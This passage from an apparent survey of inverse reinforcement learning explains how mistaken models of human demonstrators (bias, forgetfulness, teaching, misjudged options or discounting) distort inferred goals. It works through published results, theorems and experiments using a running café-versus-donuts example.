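People can also be wrong in a consistent way for no reason that anyone has identified. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model this with someone who has three routes to work and takes the second-best one four days running. The ordinary Boltzmann model, given the known lengths of the routes, still predicts the best route on the fifth day, because it treats each day as a fresh choice. Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that the person chooses a whole policy:

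P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the average total reward that policy π would earn. Each observed action then changes the probabilities of the policies the person might be following, and after four days the model predicts the usual route.

They tested the new model on recordings of people playing Overcooked in pairs. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the next move no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a policy trained to imitate players in many other human games, although it adapted to each player from under three minutes of play. The model had to be given the reward, which is clear in Overcooked because the players' goal is to deliver soup.

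Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work, but a simplified case suggests what would change. Suppose β = 1 and an observer doesn't know which of two routes a person prefers, and the preferred one is better by 1. If the person makes a fresh choice every day, four days on the same route raise the odds that it is the preferred one to about 55 to 1. If the person picked a habit once, with β applied to a single day's reward, the odds are only 2.7 to 1, and further days add nothing. As with a lower β, the observer is less confident but still favors the same route, so a firm donut habit remains evidence that the person prefers donuts.

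### Mistaken beliefs, inattention and forgetting

A person with a clear goal can choose badly because they misunderstand how the world works. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider someone who watches short clips of a robot on a grid and says which they prefer. The person wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly. They wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct may conclude that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

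Marklund and Van Roy score each clip by the rewards collected in it plus the person's estimate of what will follow. When two clips end on the same square, the estimates cancel, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards. Comparisons between clips that end on different squares can then reveal the estimates. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward recovered this way ranks possible futures as the person would, even if the person's beliefs are false. The proof assumes that the person judges every clip by imagining its continuation in one consistent picture of the world. It also requires comparisons between clips, which a plain record of demonstrations doesn't contain.

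Sometimes the demonstrator has not noticed something. A driver who passes close to a cyclist may not care about cyclists or may not have seen this one, but standard IRL can represent only the first explanation. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer from a person's actions which objects they attend to. They applied the method to driving scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, but they estimated the attention of artificial agents, not human drivers.

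In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) trace false beliefs to forgetting. Their simulated person looks at an object in one room of a T-shaped maze, then has to walk to the arm that contains the same object. At every step, the person has a fixed chance of forgetting each look they remember, and they plan as well as possible given this forgetting. With perfect memory, they look once and walk straight to the right arm. With a 40% chance of forgetting, they look several times before leaving, and with a 70% chance, they may forget on the way and go back to check. With no memory, they skip the room and guess.

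After watching about 45 steps, the observer had reduced its error in estimating the rate of forgetting by 90%. Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant on these estimates. It mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people and told the most forgetful ones where to go. The observer knew the maze, the goal and the form of the memory model, so the study tests whether behaviour reveals forgetting, not what a forgetful person wants. If the observer didn't know the goal, it could mistake the trips back to the first room for a preference for that room.

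### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who watches someone find out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer might assume that the viewer has "no regret", meaning that their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer can then predict that the viewer's latest choice is the best one, and their total loss will be at most one unit more than the viewer's.

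But the observer can't learn how much the viewer likes anything else. Someone who always watches thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. If the thrillers run out, the observer won't know whether the viewer would enjoy another genre.

The paper gets further by assuming a Boltzmann learner, who keeps making random errors while their estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The observer counts how often each option occurs and takes logarithms, as with the ten dinners. The counts include early mistakes, but these make up a shrinking share. If the errors in the viewer's estimates add up to about √T over T choices, they average about 0.1 over the first 100 choices and 0.01 over the first 10,000. The observer's error shrinks at nearly the same rate, as long as every option keeps a reasonable chance of being chosen. Options the viewer rarely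 picks remain hard to value.

Some learners may never correct their mistakes. *From Observation to Intervention* models confirmation bias in someone who tries different options and updates their beliefs, but tends to perceive a bad result as good when they already expected it to be good. For example, a diner who is confident about a mediocre restaurant might remember its bad meals as good. The paper proves that such a person has a positive probability of staying with a worse option forever. If that happened, an observer who trusted the diner's latest choice would also be wrong forever.

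Actions alone cannot reveal the fixed biases mentioned earlier. Suppose two restaurants serve good meals 50% and 80% of the time, and a diner remembers every good meal correctly but remembers half of the bad ones as good. To this diner, the restaurants seem to serve good meals 75% and 90% of the time. The diner will behave exactly like an unbiased diner in a town where those are the true rates.

The proposed test for confirmation bias is to make one option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a person with a strong enough bias and a high opinion of the option keeps choosing it. The test is unpleasant for the person, and it doesn't work for every bias. For example, a diner who recognises all bad meals but overlooks some good ones will react to a run of bad meals as an unbiased diner would.

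### Demonstrators who are teaching

People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently to help it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who is just walking somewhere, takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a "pedagogic" person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

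Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes a literal person lowers the probability that the grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, while one that assumes a teacher lowers it to zero. If the person was teaching, the first robot is right to lower the probability but doesn't lower it enough. The second robot is wrong to be certain if the person was only walking, because such a person would take the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed.

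Milli and Dragan prove that a similar asymmetry holds whenever the person and the robot share the same goal:

teacher with literal robot ≥ literal person with literal robot ≥ literal person with pedagogic robot.

Each term measures how well the person and robot do together, for example by how often the robot infers the right reward. The first inequality holds because teaching, by definition, helps a literal robot at least as much as ordinary behaviour does. The second holds because the literal robot interprets a literal person's behaviour in the best possible way. Mistaking a teacher for a literal person is therefore never worse than the opposite mistake.

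They also used data from 60 people who moved around a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted two points. Half the task descriptions mentioned only the person's own score.

The other half said that a learner would watch the demonstration and the learner's later score would be added as a bonus. As the theorem predicts, reading literal people as teachers gave worse inferences than reading teachers literally. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better with the people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot used a leading model of human teaching, which was fitted to this kind of data and predicted people's actions fairly well. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and that this hurts a robot that relies on teaching more than it hurts a literal one. Letting the robot estimate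 how much each person was teaching made no difference.

Taking the demonstrations literally was fairly safe here partly because the robot had few goals to consider. People who were teaching often walked in loops over safe tiles to show that the colour was harmless. The eight candidate rewards differed only in which colours they penalised, so the loops could only suggest that a colour was safe. If a literal learner also considered whether people enjoy orange tiles, it could take the same loops as a sign that they do, and a cloned policy would copy the loops.

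## What a wrong model of the demonstrator does to the inferred goal

If a learner has the wrong model of the person in the donut example, watching for longer can make it more certain of the wrong goal. Suppose it considers only two explanations, both using the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Either the person prefers donuts by 0.85, which predicts donuts on 70% of evenings, or they prefer the café by 0.85, which predicts donuts on 30%. Each donut evening multiplies the odds in favour of donuts by 7/3, and each café evening divides them by the same amount. Seven donut evenings and three café evenings give odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1. A hundred evenings in the same proportion give (7/3)^40, or about 5 × 10^14 to 1.

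If temptation caused this pattern, the café explanation had the right goal, and the extra ninety evenings only made the learner more confident in the wrong one. A strong prior would delay this error but not prevent it. A learner that started with million-to-one odds in favour of the café would favour donuts after about 41 evenings. If the learner also considered that the person might prefer the café but give in to temptation, the dinners would not change the odds between that explanation and a preference for donuts, so the learner would at least remain unsure.

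Every model of a person is wrong somewhere, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate consider the problem manageable if a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate inferred reward, but perhaps insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

### When a wrong model still finds the right goal

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the way the person really behaves. Each of them turns a reward into a policy. The learner sees the policy that the person's true reward R* produces, and with unlimited data it settles on a reward R′ that would produce the same policy under its own model:

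f(R′) = g(R*).

The model is robust to the error if R′ is equivalent to R* whatever the true reward is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Suppose someone likes the café best, then noodles, then donuts, and the learner swaps the last two. The learner still has the right optimal policy, which is enough for a helper that can always order from the café. If the café is fully booked, the helper will order donuts when the person would rather have noodles.

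The optimality model assumes that people take only the best actions. It takes the observed actions to be exactly the set of best actions, so any mistake changes the inferred goal. Since the person in the example ate at both restaurants, the model implies that they like both equally. Even when the person really is optimal, the model generally cannot recover the full ranking, because someone who never makes a mistake never shows which of two mistakes would be worse.

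The Boltzmann model does much better. It recovers the right optimal policies if the person's most common actions in every situation are the best ones, and it can fail if they are not. How often the person takes each of the other actions hardly matters. For example, worse mistakes need not be rarer. The theorem also requires that people take every action at least occasionally, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without this. For the ten dinners, the condition on the most common actions holds if the person prefers donuts and fails if they prefer the café.

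The condition applies to every step, and "best" means best for someone who acts perfectly afterwards. The sophisticated walkers in Evans and colleagues' work can therefore violate it even if they eat at the café every night, because someone who could pass the donut shop without stopping would not need their detour. A Boltzmann learner might infer that they enjoy something about the longer route.

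The stronger standard, recovering the full ranking, is much harder to meet. The Boltzmann model meets it only if its sole error is the value of β. A wrong β rescales the inferred rewards without changing their order. This result assumes unlimited data and allows rewards on any scale, so it does not conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating β does harm.

Under the stronger standard, the maximum-entropy model, which uses the "soft" values described earlier, also tolerates a wrong noise level but no other error. It is not interchangeable with the Boltzmann model. Suppose two of three routes share a first stretch, and the separate route is better than either by 0.1. A person who follows the maximum-entropy model with β = 1 takes the separate route only 36% of the time, because the shared stretch leads to two good routes. They therefore start on the shared stretch more often,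 even though the separate route is best, and a learner using the Boltzmann model infers that the shared stretch is better by 0.59.

| Assumed model | Recovers the optimal policies | Recovers the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only if the model is exactly right | Not in general, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | If the best actions are the most common in every situation | If only β is wrong |
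| Maximum entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | If only the noise level is wrong |

### Small errors with large effects

These standards do not distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, rescales both rewards to the same size and compares what is left. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, about 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they rank policies in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that acting on the wrong reward loses only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

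By this measure, tiny changes in behaviour can cause the largest possible error. Suppose someone prefers the café by 0.05, so that the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts they will choose it on about 51% of evenings. If temptation adds 0.1 to the appeal of donuts, this falls to about 49%. The learner then infers that donuts are better by 0.05, which reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can rule out such reversals, however small the change in behaviour.

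Fixing the overall size of the rewards, to exclude people with very weak preferences, does not remove this problem. A reward can be large and still have little effect on behaviour, because it can contain large amounts that cancel out.

Rewards and penalties that nearly cancel also make the inferred reward sensitive to the discount rate. Suppose someone can walk home directly or through a park, and prefers the park by 1. The learner assumes that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, when the true factor is 0.95. A reward of 1 for entering the park fits the person's behaviour. So does a reward of 91 for entering and −100 for leaving one step later, because 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1. If the learner infers the second version and a helper plans with the true factor, the park is worth 91 − 0.95 × 100 = −4, and the helper avoids it.

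A more accurate discount rate would not guarantee a better result. If the true factor were 0.901, the amounts 1,801 and −2,000 would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate have proved that, for all three standard models, any error in the rate, however small, can make the inferred reward about as far from the truth as an unrelated one. In 2023, they had expected a nearly correct rate to give a nearly correct ranking. The result is a problem because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary considerably.

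If the helper planned with the same wrong factor of 0.9, the two errors would cancel and it would choose the park. But the errors cancel only in the surroundings where the learner watched the person. In those surroundings, the helper could simply have copied the person's most common action.

The same theorem holds for errors about how actions lead to outcomes. For example, a person crossing ice who steps to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. A learner that thinks the floor is dry sees the person choose to step right and infers a reward of 1 for moving straight to the right. Because it believes that diagonal moves never happen, its data don't limit the reward it gives them. If it happens to give each diagonal move a reward of −10, a step to the right on ice has an expected reward of (1 − 10 − 10)/3, or about −6.3.

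These are worst cases. A learner that favours small or simple rewards would not choose rewards of 91 and −100 when a single reward of 1 fits equally well. Skalse and Abate accept that a narrower set of candidate rewards might remove the problem, as long as the set still contains the true reward. In the extreme case where only one step can carry a reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are optimal.

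### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, but also start with a worst case. They describe a reward by one or more numbers θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. In their example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they want it low or high. The person follows the Boltzmann model, except that when they want the dial low, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose any given point in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person lands in it less than once in a thousand tries, so the model is almost exactly right. But if the only recorded setting is 1, the learner infers that the person wants the dial high.

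Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a person for any set of demonstrations, as long as the actions are continuous. They think this is unlikely to matter in practice, because the construction places the bias exactly on the recorded actions, and a person with that bias would hardly ever produce those demonstrations.

Their positive result limits the damage:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × model error.

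The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of the person's action to the probability the model gives it under the true reward. The number c measures how quickly the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. With c = 0.5 and a model error of 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04, so θ is typically off by no more than 0.2.

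With unlimited data, the true reward θ fits the behaviour less well than a perfect model would, and the gap is exactly the model error. The θ the learner chooses fits at least as well as the true one but no better than a perfect model, so the two differ in fit by at most the model error. If the fit worsens by at least (c/2) × d² at a distance d from the learner's θ, then a small model error means the true θ is close to it.

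This requires each action's probability to be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as θ increases, it must not become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem in which this condition fails. Going up is the best move when θ is low or high, but not when it is in between.

The paper shows that, under the same conditions, errors about discounting or about the effects of actions increase the model error at most proportionally. It tests this in small grids where simulated people could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others gave too little weight to the future. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner inferred the landing pad's location from players who misjudged their engines or were still learning. In all these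 tests, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the model error.

Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these people and treated it as the true human behaviour. The learner modelled the demonstrator as a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one, and it inferred the pad's position more accurately as the share of the human policy increased.

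This is encouraging but limited evidence. Each experiment had only one unknown number, so the inferred reward couldn't contain large amounts that cancel each other out. The improved models also moved straight towards the correct one. In practice, researchers don't know the correct model, and they might fix one bias while leaving another that had been offsetting it. Still, Chan and colleagues found in simulations that a rough model of the right bias often beat a model of random error.

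### Why the two sets of results differ

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that one value of θ fits best and that the fit gets worse in every direction away from it. In the park example, the learner can add 90 for entering and subtract 100 for leaving without changing the fit, so no positive c exists and the bound does not apply. Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption of a unique best fit because most real problems also violate it.

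The two papers also measure error differently. The slight temptation of 0.1 moves the inferred preference by 0.1, from 0.05 in favour of the café to 0.05 in favour of donuts. The squared error is only 0.01, which Hong and colleagues would count as small, but Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the largest possible. A helper that acts on the wrong preference makes each dinner worse by only 0.05, but that is the whole difference in value between the two options. Hong and colleagues compare the rewards directly because a learner may not know where someone will later use the reward it infers, and some environments greatly magnify small differences.

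Their guarantee for nearly correct models also offers little protection against a strong bias, because the bound can hold while the learner gets the goal wrong. The person who preferred the café by 1.39 but felt a temptation worth 2.23 in the evening chooses donuts on 70% of evenings. The Boltzmann model predicts 20%, which gives a model error of 0.58. If the candidate preferences run from −1.5 to 1.5, c is about 0.15, and the bound allows an error of up to 2.8. The actual error of 2.23 is within the bound but more than enough to make the learner infer a preference for donuts.

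### Options the person did not have

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. They never notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes they compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

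This error changes the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which should sum over only the options the person considered. Suppose the café was closed on the seven donut evenings and the person knew it. Donuts then have probability 1 on those evenings under every reward, so those evenings provide no evidence about the reward. The other three evenings favour the café by (7/3)^3, or about 13 to 1. A learner that thinks the café was open every night gets 30 to 1 in favour of donuts from the same record.

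Freedman and colleagues simulated errors about which options the person had, using grids containing lava where the person demonstrates the best path they know of. Some errors did no harm on average. If the person would choose the same path from the real list of options as from the list the learner assumes, and the learner is as likely to assume too many options as too few, then swapping the two lists turns a loss into an equal gain. The expected loss is therefore zero compared with a learner that knows the real options.

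The worst results came when the person couldn't take the best path but could take others that were missing from the learner's list of options. The average loss was 2.06, and one case reached 24.7. When the list included all the person's options, the average was only 0.23. In one example, the person had two poor paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list omitted the other poor path but included several shorter, safer ones that the person couldn't take. The chosen path was the worst on the list, so the learner inferred that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava.

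Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt, because the person's choice is then less likely to be the worst on the list. This may be a reasonable default, but it would not help with the peanuts or the closed café, where the learner already assumes too many options. The experiments also used mostly random sets of options, with 24 cases of each kind, so they don't show how often real people's oversights would cause each kind of error. One kind is easy to detect, because if someone does something the learner thought impossible, its list must be wrong. The learner can then fall back on a safe default.

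### Experts who pursue a nearby goal

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a milder result for a narrower kind of error. Their learner chooses the environments in which it watches an expert. This helps with rewards that contain cancelling amounts, because amounts that cancel in one environment may not cancel in another. The expert follows the maximum-entropy model but pursues a slightly wrong reward, for instance because they have misunderstood the task a little. Up to constant factors, the bound is

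learner's loss ≤ estimation error + expert's own loss.

Both losses compare a policy with the best one under the true reward, and the bound applies to every environment the learner could have chosen. The estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but the expert's loss does not shrink with more demonstrations. If the expert loses very little by being slightly mistaken, the learner will also lose little, but the bound gives no reason to expect the learner to correct the expert's mistake.

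Villin and colleagues treat assuming the wrong noise level for the demonstrator as a special case, because it amounts to rescaling the reward. The resulting loss grows at most with the square of the mismatch.

The result requires a single nearby reward to explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. Someone who orders from the café in the morning and eats donuts in the evening doesn't meet this requirement, unless the reward can depend on the time of day. The main experiments test how well the learner chooses environments, but not how well it copes with a mistaken expert, because the simulated experts followed the assumed model exactly.

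## Learning a demonstrator's errors from tasks with known goals

Instead of assuming how goals turn into behaviour, a learner can measure it by watching people whose goals it already knows. Ghosal and colleagues did this for a single number, β, but the idea works for any pattern of error. Suppose we know that certain people prefer the café, and we find that they still buy donuts on 70% of the evenings when they pass the donut shop. People who we know prefer donuts buy them on 95% of such evenings. Now someone whose preference we don't know passes the shop on ten evenings and buys donuts on seven. The probability of their record is

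café-lover: 0.7^7 × 0.3^3 ≈ 0.0022,

donut-lover: 0.95^7 × 0.05^3 ≈ 0.000087.

If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 25 to 1 that this person prefers the café. An evening when the person buys a donut is weak evidence because both groups buy donuts often, but someone who prefers the café is six times as likely to go there on a given evening as someone who prefers donuts.

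Knowing some of the goals gets around the theorem that behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes. But the answer depends on estimating the rates accurately. If donut-lovers bought donuts on 90% of evenings instead of 95%, a difference of one dinner in a sample of twenty, the odds would fall to less than 5 to 1.

### Learning a planner first

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn a demonstrator's errors without a list of possible biases. Their simulated demonstrators moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged how often their moves would go astray. There were six kinds, each with a noisy version, for twelve in all.

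Their first algorithm uses known goals and has two steps:

1. Take 7,000 grids with known rewards and train a network to turn each grid and its rewards into the demonstrator's policy. The network's layers resemble the repeated calculations of a planning algorithm.
2. Freeze the network. For each of 1,000 new grids, adjust a guessed reward until the network's output matches the policy the demonstrator followed there.

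This method requires the demonstrator to plan the same way in similar environments. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

The second algorithm works without known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the guessed rewards together to fit the demonstrations. Without the initial imitation training, it obtained only about 3% of the possible reward, because nothing in its training favored a planner that seeks reward over one that avoids it.

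The table shows the percentage of the possible reward that a helper earned by planning with the inferred reward. "Tempted" means a walker who doesn't expect to give in to temptation.

| Method | Average of all twelve | Optimal | Tempted | Tempted and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 79.7 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
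| First algorithm (known goals) | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 98.5 |
| Second algorithm (near-optimality) | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 47.7 |

Learning the errors worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But for all six demonstrators without noise, an exact planner that assumed optimality did better than either algorithm, even though the assumption was wrong for five of them. For those five, the network's imprecise planning hurt performance more than the wrong assumption did. The scoring was also lenient, because a helper could do well just by finding the best square and staying there. In 2019, Shah and colleagues concluded that practical systems would need to combine learning with known biases for some time.

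### From behaviour straight to reward

Later work removed the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (SRI; Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer rewards directly from demonstrations, without predicting what anyone would do. SRI treats behaviour as an indication of a goal, so the demonstrator could just point instead of attempting the task.

The training data consist of many tasks with known rewards. Each task comes with some demonstrations and a separate set of situations labelled with their rewards. One part of the network compresses the demonstrations into a list of numbers that describes the task. Another part combines this list with a situation s and predicts the reward there. Training minimises

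the average of (predicted reward − true reward)²

over tasks and situations. The labelled situations need not appear in the demonstrations. They should cover the places a helper might later go, which may be places the demonstrator never visited.

The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the preferred restaurant is worth 1 and the other 0. If the odds are 25 to 1 that the person prefers the café, an ideal SRI network would predict about 0.96 for the café and 0.04 for donuts. A helper needs only these averages to choose the plan with the highest expected reward, because adding up the average rewards for a plan gives its expected total.

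Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the training data grow, SRI's predictions converge on these averages and the resulting policies earn the highest expected reward achievable from the demonstrations. The theorem requires bounded total rewards, a reward that varies continuously between situations, and labelled situations covering everywhere the helper could go. The network must be able to represent the right answer, and training must find the best possible fit. Most importantly, new demonstrations must come from the same distribution as the training data.

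This is a guarantee about averages. If café-lovers and donut-lovers both bought donuts on 70% of evenings, SRI could not tell them apart, however many people it trained on. SRI also learns how common each goal is in its training data. If nine in ten people there preferred donuts, the odds in favour of the café for the person in the example would drop from 25:1 to about 3:1. The lower odds are correct if that person comes from the same population, but misleading if the researchers found donut-lovers easier to recruit.

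On the 2019 grids, a version of SRI that takes whole policies as input came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. It matched or beat the older algorithm with known goals in every case, although 5,000 examples is not a large training set for a network with no built-in knowledge of planning. The poor trade-off in the earlier results therefore seems to have come from the method, not from the idea of learning errors from known goals.

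The harder tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. SRI normally trained on 1,280 tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled situations for each. The score is 0 if the arm ends up no closer to its goal than it started, and 1 if it reaches the goal. In one test the arm had to pick up an object and put it at a destination, but the demonstrator only reached towards the destination and never touched the object. SRI scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a policy trained on the true reward. Cloning and two adversarial methods scored zero or less.

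Other demonstrators made systematic errors, such as reaching for the mirror image of the goal. SRI handled these errors better than heavy random noise, even though systematic errors are usually harder to correct. Once a learner knows that someone always points to the mirror image, it can infer the goal from one gesture, but it needs repeated gestures from someone who points at random most of the time.

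The amount of data mattered a great deal. These scores are for demonstrators who circled around a wrong position:

| Training tasks | Labelled situations per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Most of SRI's failures came from gaps in the labelled situations. A policy could find a place where the network wrongly predicted a high reward and stay there. Imitation methods can guard against this by keeping the policy close to the demonstrations, but that makes no sense when the demonstrations go to the wrong place. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest staying close to the labelled situations instead, or labelling new ones as the policy reaches them. Their demonstrators were all scripted, so the results don't show how well SRI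 would work with people.

### One imitation policy for each goal

When there are only a few possible goals, ordinary imitation learning can serve as the demonstrator model. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate imitation policy for each goal on demonstrations by someone pursuing it. Given the start of a new path, it chooses the goal whose policy's actions best match that path.

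In their example, a person leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or an office to the south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally long, but the person nearly always takes the northern one, through a park. If they set off east, a model that assumes shortest paths assigns equal probability to both destinations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person starts east on 5% of trips to the shop and 50% of trips to the office. Then heading east favours the office by 10 to 1. Inferring the destination doesn't require knowing whether the love of parks is a bias or a preference.

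In small grid tasks with a consistent bias of this kind, GRAIL recognised the goal almost perfectly, while an older method based on reinforcement learning did little better than chance. In another test, the demonstrators made pointless turns before every move. With six possible goals and the first 30% of the path visible, GRAIL with behaviour cloning scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.57 for the older method. With two goals and 10% of the path visible, GRAIL scored slightly lower than the older method, at 0.80 against 0.83.

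GRAIL can only return a goal from its list, so if the person is going to the library, it still returns the shop or the office. The demonstrations were also synthetic and labeled with the correct goal, and the grid tasks had only seven training paths per goal.

### Correcting one person at a time

People err in different ways, so an average correction may suit nobody. *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) uses calibration tasks to estimate each person's style. Participants watched a simulated car drive and turned a steering wheel to show how it should steer. Some turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and some reacted late.

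For the calibration drives, a planning algorithm computed the correct steering at each moment. A network learned to predict the difference between the person's steering and the correct steering, using the person's movements just before and after that moment and a short list of numbers describing their style. The researchers trained the network on data from 76 people. Another 42 people then did the calibration drives, and the researchers used these to fit each person's style numbers while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

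The corrections improved the new participants' steering labels by 37.6%. When the car was taught to drive to a large orange ball, it reached the ball 2.1 times as often with these participants' corrected labels as with their uncorrected ones. The method helped more for people who tended to react later. This is better evidence than most in this field because the errors came from real people and the correction worked on a task outside the calibration set.

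However, the test task closely resembled the calibration drives, and the method assumes that a person's style stays constant. It also treats the planning algorithm's steering as correct, even though a driver who wants to reach the ball may prefer a different path. If someone steers wide of obstacles because they dislike driving close to them, the network could learn to remove this as an error.

### Do errors carry over?

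All these methods assume that people make similar errors whether or not the learner knows their goals. In the ten-dinner example, suppose the rates of 95% and 70% were measured on a street with an especially tempting donut shop. On the new person's street, the true rates are 80% for donut-lovers and 40% for café-lovers. The same record then favours donuts by almost 5 to 1, but a learner using the old rates would still favour the café by 25 to 1.

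Some evidence suggests that people behave consistently across tasks. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected about 260,000 decisions from 591 people, each of whom did several of twelve tasks. The tasks covered learning from rewards, choices involving risk or delay, judgements about patterns, and dealings with other people. A language model then learned to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

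For people it had not trained on, the model assigned about 4% to 9% more probability to their actual choices than Centaur did, an earlier model trained on separate experiments. It improved on Centaur whether the two tasks were of the same kind or different kinds. Some of that gain could come from familiarity with the tasks, but Asano and colleagues found that the improvement depended on giving the model earlier choices by the same person whose choices it was predicting.

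So something about a person carries over, though the gain is modest, and the study can't show that what carries over is their errors. Someone who takes risks in two tasks may be misjudging the odds in both, or may like taking risks. A proper test of the assumption would need known goals in both tasks, to measure errors in the first and check the correction in the second. Ghosal and colleagues did this in simulation, and with optimistic demonstrators the estimate did not carry over well.

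### Where known goals come from

A simulator provides exact rewards, but its demonstrators are usually simulated too. Researchers can instead assign goals to real people, as in the driving study. This works for clumsy steering, which probably doesn't depend much on who chose the destination. It is less convincing for temptation, because someone paid to walk to a café may find it easier to pass the donut shop than someone walking home from work.

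We could also ask people what they want, but some errors in their answers distort the calibration much more than others. If one in five self-described café-lovers really prefers donuts, the measured rate for café-lovers rises from 70% to 75%, and the odds in the example hardly change. But if one in five self-described donut-lovers really prefers the café, the measured rate for donut-lovers falls from 95% to 90%, and the odds drop from 25:1 to less than 5:1.

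Identifying the café-lovers by their behaviour would be worse. If we call someone a café-lover only when they usually eat at the café, nobody in that group buys donuts on 70% of evenings. The calibration data would then contain the assumption they were supposed to test. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to learn from estimated rewards, such as those inferred from people's comparisons or facial expressions.

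### Asking a language model

Language models might replace some of this data, because they train on a great deal of writing about what people want and the mistakes they make. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested GPT-4o on a scenario in which a person looking for lunch walks past a Chinese restaurant until they can see a Japanese one, finds that it is closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. The natural reading is that they like Japanese food best and Chinese food second.

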